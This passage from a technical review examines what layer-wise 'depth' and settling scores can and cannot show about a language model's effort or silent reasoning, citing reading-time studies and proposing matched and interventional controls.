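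where v(i) is the midpoint of the step from layer i−1 to layer i, as a share of the network. The score is therefore the average depth at which the surprisal changes. In a four-layer model, a word whose surprisal goes 10, 4, 3, 2, 2 has a D of 0.22, and one whose surprisal goes 10, 10, 9, 8, 2 has a D of 0.78. Both words end up equally surprising, but the model resolves the second one later.

Riccio and Maturo used ten GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models and about 82,000 words from eight English reading datasets. People spent longer on words that the models resolved late, and on the words after them, than on equally surprising words resolved early. Adding D improved predictions of reading time that already accounted for word length, frequency, final surprisal, output entropy and the surprisal at the best single middle layer.

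Two further checks make an artefact less likely. The gain disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of the layers before calculating D, and it didn't appear in networks with untrained weights. However, the gain was only about 2% as large as the gain from final surprisal itself, and it varied a lot between datasets. When Riccio and Maturo treated the eight datasets as a sample of all possible ones, the average gain was no longer distinguishable from zero, although it was still positive compared with the shuffled version.

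Measures closer to settling depth added nothing. These included the depth after which surprisal stayed within 10% of its range from the final value, and the layer after which the top token stopped changing. A threshold may be too crude. In the ten models, 60% to 89% of words reached 90% of their total change only in the top fifth of the network, so a score based on that point would treat most words as late.

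The researchers leave open whether D measures effort and offer two explanations. Reading time may increase with the amount of computation a prediction needs, or people's expectations may differ from the model's final probabilities, so that readings from earlier layers help estimate those expectations. They propose testing these explanations with experiments that vary the computation a prediction needs while keeping its probability fixed. Similar experiments would help establish whether any depth score measures a model's effort.

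### What each score can show

| Score | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution size | A layer moved the residual stream by a certain amount | The movement mattered to the answer |
| Depth score | What later layers add at later tokens depends on earlier or later parts of the network | Hard problems use no more layers, or late layers do little for the current token |
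| Settling depth | A particular lens first came close to the final prediction at this layer | The model computed the prediction there, or found it hard |
| Exit layer | A system could stop here at a stated cost in accuracy | The token was easy, or an ordinary model would be ready at the same layer |
| Pruning tolerance | The remaining layers can do a particular task without the removed ones | The removed layers did nothing in the full model |
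| Effective depth | A chosen statistic crosses its threshold at this layer | The layers after it are useless, or those before it are reasoning |

The exit-layer row covers estimates of how much computation a system could save. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) gives such an estimate for a model that runs the same layers 24 times. The model's top choice was already final by loop 16 for about half of the tokens, but became final only at loop 24 for 19.1% of them. Stopping at loop 16 for the tokens that were already final would have saved about a sixth of all loops. This is a reasonable estimate of what a perfect stopping rule could achieve, although the text came from the model's training documents, and the top choice might become final later on unfamiliar text. These results don't show that the tokens that took all 24 loops needed more reasoning.

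Pruning results are hard to interpret because removing layers has side effects of its own. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) studies looped models, which repeat their layers. As a negative control, it makes the same cuts in ordinary transformers, where the suspected side effects shouldn't occur. If the two kinds of model respond differently, the result is more likely to reflect the looped model than the method of cutting. The paper also compares a training run that uses a fixed number of loops with one that varies the number, to separate the effect of the training schedule from that of extra training steps.

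### Controls for a stronger claim

To infer reasoning or effort from a depth score, researchers would need at least to match tokens and output entropy, use more than one lens, intervene on the layers in question, and make the comparison within one model.

Matching words by predictability matters because less predictable words tend to resolve later. Riccio and Maturo found a positive correlation between D and final surprisal in 79 of 80 combinations of model and dataset. Gupta and colleagues found that function words become readable early on average, but when Riccio and Maturo compared words with similar surprisal, function words were slightly more common in the late group than in the early one (55% against 50%). The two studies measured depth differently, so these results don't directly contradict each other, but they do show that a difference between kinds of word may partly be a difference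 in predictability. "The" was common in both groups, so even comparisons of the same word need similar contexts.

Using several lenses guards against mistaking a change of coordinates for a change in the prediction. Riccio and Maturo's result depends on the lens. When they left out the readout taken before the first layer, D still improved predictions with the tuned lens, but the gain was close to zero when they used the logit lens for both D and the control variables. The developers of the tuned lens now describe the released versions that Riccio and Maturo used as severely undertrained, so better lenses might give yet another result.

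Agreement between lenses still wouldn't show that the model uses what they reveal. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never rank first. Skipping or patching the relevant layers directly tests whether the model uses the information, although other layers can compensate for a removed one. Replacing one intermediate result with another usually gives clearer evidence, because researchers can predict the new answer.

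Comparing answers from one model avoids differences in how models store their predictions. Curth and colleagues saw such differences even between similar architectures. The prompt format and reasoning level should also stay the same. An untrained copy of the model is a useful baseline because Lioubashevski and colleagues found that some settling patterns appear even with random weights.

### Testing whether a model reasoned silently

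Suppose a 36-layer model reads the story about Kenneth's family and answers "grandson" without writing any steps, and the answer settles at layer 33. This late settling doesn't establish that the model reasoned silently before answering. In testable terms, silent reasoning would mean that the model worked out an intermediate result, such as Gregory being Kenneth's son, and used it to reach "grandson". The answer could also have settled late because the model was choosing between "grandson" and "nephew" based on weak associations.

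The matched comparison would be a two-relation story in which the answer is also "grandson" and the model is about equally certain of it. If the answer settles at layer 33 in that story too, the late settling isn't evidence of extra steps. If it settles much earlier, the researchers should check whether the difference also appears with the tuned and Jacobian lenses. The Jacobian lens might also show the intermediate relation, but not finding it would be only weak evidence that the model didn't compute it.

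Researchers could then change that intermediate result inside the model, so that Gregory becomes Kenneth's brother while the text stays the same. Gregory's son Jim would then be Kenneth's nephew, and so would Jim's brothers. If the model uses the intermediate result, its answer should change to "nephew", much as replacing "spider" with "ant" changed Claude's answer. Making the change at one layer at a time would show when the model uses the result. The answer shouldn't change to "nephew" after a random change of the same size, or after the original change in a story that states outright that Juan is Kenneth's grandson.

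Curth and colleagues already use much of this design, but they change relations stated in the story rather than results the model has to work out. They also use only one lens and don't match the stories by output entropy.

A model may have reasoned silently even if its answer settles in an early layer. It might combine relations while it is still processing the story, as Curth and colleagues' fine-tuned models did, and then need only a few layers at the last token. To test for this, researchers would have to intervene at earlier tokens as well.
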